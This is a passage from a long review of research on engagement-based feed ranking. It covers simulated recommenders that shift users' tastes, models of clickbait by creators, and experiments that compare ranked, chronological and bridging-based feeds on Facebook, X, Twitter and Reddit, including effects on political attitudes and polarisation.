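The ordinary long-run learner got 31% more engagement than the next-step learner, but judged by people's original preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. It moved almost everyone towards the same part of the circle. The next-step learner moved people in the same direction, but less far.

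With the penalty, the long-run learner chose items that suited people's original tastes far better, but its engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though companies that celebrate a 1% gain in viewing time would not. It may be fairer to compare the penalised learner with the ordinary next-step learner, since many feeds work that way, and against that baseline its engagement was 8% lower.

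A real company cannot observe users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from what people saw and chose. The ranking of the long-run recommenders stayed the same, but the model overestimated how well the harmful ones did. It scored the ordinary long-run recommender at 1.28 for satisfying users' original tastes, when the true figure was −0.08. A platform that used such a model to check a new system before launch could underestimate how much the system would shift users' tastes.

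*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* proposes another remedy, which is to reward a system for the clicks it would have received if the person's opinions had not changed, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who develops an interest in politics on their own would then keep getting a feed based on their old interests. Any remedy of this kind must separate the changes a feed causes from the changes people make themselves, and random recommendations are only a crude way to do that.

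### How creators adapt to the score

The content available to a feed also changes, because creators learn what the ranking rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for a recommendation and can put effort into quality, tricks such as clickbait, or both. Both raise engagement. Tricks do so with less effort but make a post worse for the reader, whereas quality makes it better. Readers skip any post that would leave them worse off than their alternatives.

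In a simple version of the model, a post with no added quality or tricks is worth 1 to the reader. Each unit of quality raises that value by 1, and each unit of tricks lowers it by 1, but both raise engagement by 1. A unit of quality takes the creator 1 unit of effort, while tricks take almost no effort. A creator who wants the most engagement therefore adds tricks until the post is worth nothing to the reader. Beyond that point, the creator must add a unit of quality with each unit of tricks to keep the reader from leaving. A post with 1 unit of quality therefore has 2 units of tricks, and a post with 3 units of quality has 4.

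Clickbait and quality therefore rise together in the model instead of replacing each other. This is the central result of Immorlica and colleagues, who found the same positive relationship in a set of Twitter posts. The Twitter finding supports the model only weakly, since some creators may be good at both.

The simple version also shows why engagement ranking can be worse for readers than random recommendations. If the platform picks posts at random, neither quality nor tricks help a creator win, so creators publish plain posts, which are worth 1 to the reader. The winning posts under engagement ranking are worth about 0.

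Making tricks harder can lower quality. Suppose a creator will put in 1 unit of effort to win. If tricks take no effort, all of it goes into quality, which reaches 1. If each unit of tricks takes 0.5 units of effort, the creator produces a quality of only 1/3, along with 4/3 units of tricks. Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might raise average quality by being open about its metric, because that makes gaming easier. X's publication of its weights would be an example. In the simple version of the model, however, readers gain nothing from the extra quality, because extra tricks cancel it out.

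The model leaves out deception, such as misleading thumbnails, because it assumes readers can judge a post before they open it. Cunningham sketches a model that includes deception, in which honest publishers print the most clickable headlines that are true and dishonest ones print whatever is most clickable. Readers learn to distrust exciting headlines, but they cannot tell which ones are false.

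In the resulting balance, all headlines with an appeal below some level κ are true. Above κ, the share of true headlines is κ divided by the headline's appeal. If κ is 2, half of the headlines with an appeal of 4 are true, and a quarter of those with an appeal of 8. Readers discount headlines above κ just enough to click on all of them equally often. They still get more out of headlines that attract more clicks, even though a smaller share of those are true. They would do better if the platform also removed the false ones.

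### From simulated users to real ones

The simulations of preference shift are limited because their designers wrote the rules by which users change, then tested whether a learning method would exploit those rules. Krueger and colleagues made every recommendation shift someone's interests, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run learner would act on its incentive to shift preferences. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis that simulates political opinion, went further and used rewards designed to encourage manipulation. It expressly does not claim that such manipulation is happening, or even that current systems are capable of it.

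These experiments are good evidence that a capable system trained to maximise long-run engagement will change people's tastes if that is an easy way to get more clicks. But they don't show that real people's tastes are that easy to change, or that a system could learn how to change them from data as noisy as return visits. The experiments could also underestimate the problem, because a real feed can choose from millions of items and has years to influence someone.

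*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) justifies relying on simulation on the grounds that nobody can observe what a real person would have experienced without the recommendation. This is true of any one person, but a randomised experiment can estimate the average difference between groups. In one such experiment, the bedtime campaign, a temporary change in the feed had a lasting effect on behaviour. But people at the company chose that change for another purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learning algorithm would have found it.

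A platform could test Russell's argument on real people by giving one random group a next-click ranker and another a long-run ranker for several months, then giving both groups the same feed. Their choices should soon become similar if the long-run ranker had only been better at finding things people already liked, but should continue to differ if it had changed their tastes. Asking both groups what they wanted to see, before and after, would help show whether they welcomed the change.

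## Experiments that switch engagement ranking on or off

The best-known experiments on real people compare a platform's usual ranking with a chronological feed, which is simpler than comparing next-click training with long-run training. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, and the users' political attitudes did not measurably change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the ranking on for some X users, whose opinions on several issues became more conservative. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about tweets from both kinds of feed, without changing the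 feeds themselves. The algorithm chose angrier tweets, and users liked its political tweets less than those from the chronological feed.

| | Guess and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues | Milli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook and Instagram | X | Twitter, now X |
| Dates | 24 September to 23 December 2020 | July to September 2023 | 11 to 27 February 2023 |
| US users | more than 20,000 on each platform | 4,965 | 806 |
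| What changed | three months with a chronological feed | seven weeks with a ranked or a chronological feed | nothing; users rated the first ten tweets of each feed |
| Company's part | Meta ran the study with academics | none | none |

Researchers usually report effects on attitudes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary. An effect of 0.1 SD would move a person from the middle of a group to just above 54% of it.

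### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In August 2020, Meta invited people to take part through a message at the top of their feeds. Volunteers randomly received either their usual feed or a chronological one, and the researchers asked them to complete five surveys. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the researchers expected the chronological feed to make people less polarised, but also less informed about the campaign and less politically active.

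The chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by 21%, as Eckles (2023) notes in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*. Eckles, who once worked at Facebook, had predicted a fall of 8%, based partly on earlier tests at Facebook and Twitter. He suspects that three months gave a feedback loop time to develop. People who log in less also post less, so they get fewer likes and comments and have less reason to log in. According to Iyer, people with chronological feeds spent about 2.2 more hours on TikTok and 5.6 more on YouTube over the study.

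Switching off engagement ranking on Facebook cut the uncivil content people saw by almost half, but raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. Each had made up about 3% of the usual feed. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the rise to the loss of Meta's ranking, which demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. The share of content from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences replaced it, according to UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023).

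The researchers found no significant difference in turnout, knowledge of the campaign, disagreement over issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Eckles points to news knowledge as a possible exception. It was 0.035 SD lower with the chronological feed before the researchers weighted the sample to resemble US users in general. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a companion experiment with 23,377 users, in which cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on attitudes.

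These experiments could still have missed effects that matter. The smallest change in affective polarisation they could detect was about 0.03 SD. In the United States, affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 SD between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 SD a year. People answered the survey about six weeks into the experiment on average, so a change as large as a typical year's growth could have happened in that time without being detected.

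### The dispute over the "usual" feed

Facebook's ranking changed while the experiment was running. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, meant to reduce the visibility of news from untrustworthy sources, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that readers may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about Facebook's ranking at other times.

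Bagchi and colleagues used Meta's data on views of news links. They found that the share of views that went to untrustworthy news was about 24% lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, which covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days.

Guess and colleagues reported that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 (59/0.76). Ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content, but by roughly 22% instead of 41%.

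The true correction could be smaller, because the overlap was only partial, or larger, because a surge of election rumours may have hidden some of the effect of Meta's changes. The two teams also used different measures, with Guess and colleagues counting every post by accounts with at least two reports against them, and Bagchi and colleagues counting links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy.

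Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that replacing the usual ranking with something other than a chronological feed might give different results. This caveat does not cover changes to the usual ranking itself. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, an editor at *Science*, which published the study, said no correction was warranted but the journal cared about how people cited the paper before the next election. Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions, and both Meta and its research partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions.

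That reply addresses the suspicion that Meta interfered, but not the main criticism, that the experiment compared a chronological feed with one that Meta was deliberately cleaning up. How this affected the attitude results is harder to judge, because the public does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms the way researchers register their plans before an experiment.

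### Turning X's ranking on and off

X let its users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological feed, "Following", so Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without the company's help. They recruited active users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each one a feed at random and paid them to stay on it. About 85% reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time.

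Before the study, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the random assignment created two experiments. Among previous users of the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 stayed. Among previous users of the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed.

Switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and changed some opinions. Among the people who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and prioritised issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, more highly. An index of all the questions about policy and current news moved 0.12 SD in a conservative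 direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Most of the change was among Republicans and independents. Party loyalty, affective polarisation and well-being did not measurably change.

Switching the ranking off did not have the opposite effect. The same index rose by 0.017 SD, and the reported p-value of 0.45 implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes the −0.12 expected from a full reversal. This part of the study had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample does not explain the result.

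### Why the effect did not reverse

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each of a participant's two feeds. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the ranked feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% of ranked posts and 22% of chronological ones. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But ranking increased the conservative share from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the liberal share only from 32% to 33%.

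People who switched the ranking on also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. They still follow these accounts after the ranking is switched off, so the accounts' new posts also appear in their chronological feeds.

Gauthier and colleagues checked this by examining what each person's chronological feed contained, or would have contained, at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts made up a larger share of that feed for people who had switched to the ranked feed for seven weeks than for people who had never switched. The difference was 9 percentage points, an increase of 60%. Most participants had used the ranked feed before the study, so they had probably followed some of the accounts it promoted. Switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

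This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. The researchers had data on followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed. Those people were also unusual because they had chosen not to use the default feed. They were slightly older than the others, more often had a degree and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who want control over their feed may differ in ways the surveys did not measure. A more direct test would be to switch the ranking on for chronological users, then off again, and survey them some weeks later.

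The experiment also cannot show whether optimising for engagement caused the conservative shift. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which happened to be more conservative at the time. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on what a platform's owner wants. The study ran about a year before Elon Musk endorsed Trump, and X has since replaced the ranking model.

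### What users thought of the algorithm's choices

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets rather than opinions after several weeks. They mixed the tweets from both feeds in random order and asked readers, for each one, what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Of the political tweets it chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt angrier after reading the algorithm's selection (by 0.27 SD) and thought worse of their political opponents (by 0.17 SD).

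Milli and colleagues predicted that the algorithm's tweets would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test their rankings for retention, and that good feelings should bring people back. Happiness did rise, by 0.12 SD, but anger, sadness and anxiety also rose.

When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, people rated those in the ranked feed only 0.06 SD higher than those in the chronological feed, and they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. That extra time seems to have come with little extra satisfaction, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that use is a poor measure of value. The evidence is indirect, though, because people rated individual tweets rather than whole sessions.

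*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a study in which X's feed favoured posts that clashed with users' values, particularly for left-leaning users. The researchers suggest that people reply to posts they object to, and that the system treats those replies as a sign of interest. In the formula Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

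Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the ranked one, but more one-sided. It had fewer partisan tweets mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed did not give readers a significantly better view of their opponents than the ranked feed did.

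A feed based on stated preferences could therefore be more pleasant while showing people fewer views they dislike. Engagement ranking had increased exposure to the other political side, which accounted for 16% of political tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and 11% in the chronological feed.

The risk may be smaller on a real platform. Milli and colleagues could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so few may have been polite tweets from political opponents. When they broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed contained far fewer attacks and no longer showed people more of their own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

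### What could reconcile the results

Neither of the two longer experiments changed affective polarisation, but experiments with redesigned rankings, such as *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), have.

The studies appear to conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. Someone can feel angry after one tweet without liking the other party any less a month later. Opinions about a new criminal investigation are also probably easier to change than loyalty to a party. The effect sizes are not directly comparable either, because Milli and colleagues measured variation in reactions to tweets, while Gauthier and colleagues measured variation in people's attitudes.

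The direction of the switch matters too. Guess and colleagues only switched ranking off on Facebook, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on attitudes when they switched it off on X. The Facebook result is therefore compatible with ranking having influenced people before the study began, but does not show that it did, because no participant went from a chronological feed to a ranked one.

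About half of the posts in the X study were political, compared with 14% of what people saw on Facebook and 5% on Instagram. Ranking raised the political share on X from 46.5% to 50.2% but lowered it on Facebook, so turning ranking off had opposite effects on how much politics people saw on the two platforms.

The seven-week study found an effect on opinions and the three-month study did not, so duration alone cannot explain the difference. But both studies were short compared with the years many people spend on a platform.

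### One person's feed and everyone's feed

In these studies, nearly everyone who wasn't a participant kept their usual feed. A creator with a million followers has no reason to write differently because a few hundred of them now see posts in chronological order. Participants' friends also kept reading and reacting to ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced what those friends posted.

An experiment that gives a few people chronological feeds can't measure how ranking changes what creators post. In a hypothetical example, 10% of posts would be hostile if no feed were ranked. With ranking, creators learn that hostile posts spread, and the share rises to 15%. The algorithm also ranks those posts higher, so they make up 18% of what people with ranked feeds see. The experiment compares that 18% with the 15% in chronological feeds and finds an effect of 3 percentage points. The full effect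 is 8 points, but the comparison misses the 5-point rise in hostile posting because it affects both groups equally.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, makes this argument about false information. Weak or mixed effects on individual beliefs can therefore coexist with serious harm to the information supply. The effect that experiments miss could also be beneficial. For example, if demoting unreliable sources discourages them from posting, chronological feeds also become more reliable, and an experiment will understate the benefit of ranking.

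*More on experimental equilibrium effects*, by a former employee of a social media company, describes an internal report that defended ranking with a test in which a small group of users went without it for a few weeks. They spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts. The former employee objects that these users were seeing posts made for a ranked feed. When an algorithm picks out the best posts, people can publish huge amounts of mediocre material without penalty, and much of it might not exist if the feed had never been ranked. But Moehring and colleagues warn that chronological order rewards constant posting. An experiment on a few users cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on how creators would respond if everyone's feed changed.

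To measure such responses, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities, such as all users in some countries, and wait for creators to adapt. Such an experiment would have far fewer units to compare than one on individuals, and a local election or scandal could distort the result.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a chronological feed for all users. In the simulation, activity fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in about a third of the months. Attention also spread more evenly across the accounts that people already followed. These effects come entirely from redistributing attention among existing connections, so the simulation does not show how creators would change what they post.

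National trends provide a rough check on how large the missing effects could be. Affective polarisation in the United States had been rising for about 20 years before social media appeared, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries that use the same platforms show no consistent rise. Ranking may have added to polarisation since 2012, but is unlikely to be the main cause of the long-term rise.

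## Experiments that change what the ranking rewards

A chronological feed doesn't use predictions. A platform could instead keep its models and change the goal, for example by promoting posts that both sides of a dispute like or demoting posts that express contempt for political opponents. Academics have tested such rankings with browser extensions, which can rearrange a feed without the platform's help. Companies have run tests for much longer, and some of their results have leaked.

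### How bridging works

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X already uses the idea in Community Notes, which attaches a volunteer's correction to a post only if people with differing views rate the correction as helpful.

In a made-up example, 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see the same three posts:

| Post | Liberal upvotes | Conservative upvotes | Total | Smaller number ÷ larger | Smaller number |
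|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 10 | 90 | 0.13 | 10 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 85 | 0.89 | 40 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 3 |

Engagement ranking puts A first because it has the most upvotes. A bridging rule that favours the most even split puts C first, although hardly anyone likes it. Ranking by the smaller of the two numbers avoids this problem and puts B first.

Other versions of bridging use a post's wording instead of votes, and promote posts that show signs of curiosity, compassion or reasoning. A post can show all of these and still appeal to only one side.

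Agreement is also a poor goal when a question has a right answer, because a society could agree and be wrong. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, give the example of whether the sea will rise by more than 0.3 metres by 2100. They therefore tested bridging alongside "intelligence-based ranking", which promotes posts likely to make a group's average belief more accurate. Their version shows liberals the posts that conservatives upvoted and other liberals did not, and shows conservatives the reverse. The hope is that these posts contain facts inconvenient to the reader's own side.

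### A test with three-post feeds

Burton and colleagues asked about 500 Americans to vote on 72 short posts about six topics. Three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were predictions, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. The researchers then asked 1,000 other people what they believed about each topic, showed them three posts on it, and asked again. The posts came from one of five rankings: random, most votes of any kind, most upvotes from the person's own political side, bridging, or intelligence-based.

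The researchers measured how far apart people's opinions were and, for predictions, the squared error of the group's average. If the event happens (scored as 100) and the average belief rises from 60 to 70, the squared error falls from 1,600 to 900.

The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* found that ranking posts by upvotes from a person's own side left people more polarised and less accurate than any of the other rankings. This ranking was also the most like a personalised engagement feed. People nevertheless rated its posts as more insightful. Their voting may explain these results. They upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with them and 24% of those that didn't, so this ranking mostly gave them more arguments for what they already believed.

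The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports partial support for both bridging and intelligence-based ranking. Bridging brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases, and intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with random and engagement ranking. The effects were highly specific to the topic, and the alternatives did better on only some topics.

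The accuracy result depends on just three events, so a ranking could look accurate because the posts it showed happened to support the right outcomes. The groups were also artificial, and their members never talked to each other. The researchers formed them afterwards by drawing 10,000 samples of 100 people from the roughly 200 in each condition. They didn't use ordinary significance tests, because drawing more samples would have made any difference look certain.

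### Moving hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the real feeds of X users for a week in the summer of 2024. Their browser extension sent each post to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of the eight features made up about 11% of what people saw.

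In one experiment with 727 people, the extension pushed such posts far down the feed and cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added more of them and raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). These intervals are too wide to tell whether adding a few hostile posts has as large an effect as removing nearly all of them. When asked inside the feed, participants also reported anger about 5 points lower with fewer hostile posts and 5 points higher with more, but a survey the day after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their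 experience, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time, likes or reposts, but this is only weak evidence that removing hostile posts doesn't reduce engagement. People reposted 0.46% of posts with the cleaner feed and 0.74% with the ordinary one. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size, which would worry any platform. Cunningham describes a Facebook experiment in which hiding the most toxic 7% of content reduced consumption by 20%. He doubts that figure because the loss is nearly three times the amount hidden.

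### Five rankings for several months

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a project led by Jonathan Stray at Berkeley, tested five rankings at once on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose three through a competition and the other two themselves. Google's Jigsaw unit supplied some of the project's funding and the language classifiers for the two rankings the researchers chose themselves.

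When a participant opened a feed, a browser extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so that both groups had the same delay.

The rankings worked as follows:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
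- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. Both this ranking and *Uprank Bridging* moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged to be ideologically surprising, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
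- *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a smaller OpenAI model expected both an average Republican and an average Democrat to value. The researchers did not systematically check these guesses against real people's opinions.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the person's interests, up to 15% of the feed.

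The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 to get 9,386 participants who kept the extension for at least a week. Only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025, after three to four months with the new rankings. Dropout was about equal across groups, so it probably didn't bias the comparison much, but it made the estimates less precise.

Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The index combined how warmly people felt towards each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Roughly half of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party and half from feeling warmer towards the other, though neither half was statistically significant by itself. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

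Asterisks in the table mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level. The experience score combines answers to four questions, such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something that affected them negatively.

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
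| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| *Add News* | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The differences in polarisation between the rankings are too small to say which works best. None of the rankings measurably changed well-being, empathy for the other party, or support for partisan violence. *Add News* didn't achieve its main purpose of improving people's knowledge of the news.

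People's experience got slightly worse overall, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Both show posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, and *Challenging Stereotypes* also removes political posts that the person may have valued. News can also be depressing. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did best overall, since it reduced polarisation without a measurable effect on experience.

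The researchers conclude that a ranking can reduce polarisation without necessarily hurting business. This is true for X, where four of the five rankings seem to have increased use. On Facebook, *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes out of about 5.6, or 7%, which is several times the 1.39% increase in time that Kuaishou counted as a success. Total time on the three platforms hardly changed under this ranking, but Facebook doesn't benefit when people spend more time on X.

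The average effects on time that the paper highlights also look wrong. It reports −0.37 minutes for Facebook, +0.32 for X and −0.20 for Reddit across all five rankings, but these figures almost exactly match those in its supplement for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankings alone. A simple average of the five rows above is −0.29 for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit, so the increase on X is probably less than half what the paper reports.

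### Whether so small a change matters

A fall of 0.027 SD would move a person from the middle of a group to about the 49th percentile, and it could be due to chance. If there were no real effect, a result at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, but the researchers had registered ten main outcomes. With ten independent tests and no real effects, at least one would reach the 5% level about 40% of the time. However, four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation, so it was an obvious outcome to test. All five estimates also point the same way, though this is weaker evidence than it would be if they didn't share a control group.

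The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that its result is important. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. This gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. However, the confidence interval for the 1.5 degrees runs from 3.0 to just below zero, and the average gap was 40 degrees. The comparison is more modest in standard deviations, where the new rankings undid one year of growth at the rate of 0.026 SD a year that applied to the Facebook experiment.

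The team also compares its 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, and sees early signs of a replicable result. The two findings are less similar than they appear, because Piccardi and colleagues measured only warmth towards the other party. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, the comparable figure is closer to 0.7 degrees.

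One-off treatments, such as watching an advertisement or having a conversation, reduce the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off. A platform could apply a new ranking to everyone and leave it on. The team thinks the effects might compound, though several months of its rankings had no larger effect than one week of Piccardi and colleagues' intervention.

The effect would probably be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about nine minutes a day on the three sites, and most people use social media on their phones. Users who became less hostile might also share less hostile posts. Journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently if the ranking rewarded it, but an experiment on a few thousand people cannot detect that change. This effect on creators could be the largest but is the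 least certain, since creators might learn to imitate the wording that the classifiers reward.

The result is compatible with the null finding from Facebook in 2020. That experiment could barely have detected an effect of 0.03 SD, and it tested chronological order, which doesn't select for constructive posts. Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps, so that people can use such feeds outside an experiment.

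### What companies learned from their own tests

Platforms can test a ranking on millions of people for years and see its effect on both phones and computers. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Stray and Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, describe a private workshop with people from eight platforms. Participants agreed on about 20 propositions, and the organisers then looked for public evidence for each one, partly in Facebook documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021.

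The group agreed that ranking by engagement makes people more likely to keep using a platform over the long term. According to Cunningham, in experiments at various companies it typically raises the number of daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by at least 10%, compared with an unranked feed. The group also agreed that posts with high predicted engagement are often low quality, and that giving quality more weight improves long-term retention.

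A quality signal is a judgement about the post itself, such as whether it is clickbait or comes from a trustworthy source. YouTube predicts whether people would call a video sensationalist or authoritative, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Bridging treats approval from varied groups of people as a quality signal.

In 2019 Facebook tested the value of such signals by removing nearly all of them from some people's feeds, and those people used Facebook less. Iyer says the signals seemed to hurt business metrics in the short run, and their benefit appeared only over about two years. A team that judges new rankings by two-week A/B tests would therefore have rejected them.

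Short tests can also understate how much engagement ranking increases time spent on a platform. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the platform was 3% lower after ten days and still falling. In the three-month experiment of 2020, it was 21% lower. The 2018 feed kept Facebook's rules against low-quality content, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

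Cunningham gives YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time as a successful case, because it raised long-term retention.

These examples are weighted towards quality signals that help both the company and the user. But demoting abuse or extreme partisanship often lowers retention. Cunningham notes that companies do it anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because such content causes trouble with advertisers, app stores and governments.

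Facebook stopped giving political and health posts credit in its ranking for some predicted reactions, such as comments and reshares, because these tended to go with low quality. Two other platforms told the workshop that they had done the same, but the organisers could not name them.

Companies also ask people about individual posts and train a model to predict the answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. They often ask whether the person wants to see more posts like this one, or whether a comment is high quality. The model can predict a survey answer the same way it predicts a click, so the predicted answer is no harder to use in a ranking score.

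But according to Cunningham, the answers have often disappointed platforms by showing that people like posts the company regards as offensive or harmful. Companies have then tried several wordings and chosen the one whose answers best match their own measures of quality, which is how Facebook came to ask whether a post was "good for the world". A ranking that uses such a question reflects the company's values as well as the user's. Even simply asking people what they want can have side effects. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets users said they preferred, it was calmer but more one-sided.

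### When the recommender learns from the change

When a platform promotes a new kind of post, it also collects new training data, so the effects can spread well beyond the promoted posts. The clearest example is a campaign on a short-video app in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. It ran for eight days in spring 2022, and Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users for two months afterwards.

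The intervention changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos that the app served to a person in a day, because the platform raised the score of the reminder videos at night only until one had appeared in that person's feed. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Yet night-time use in the treatment group jumped during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use stayed up by about 1% for six weeks.

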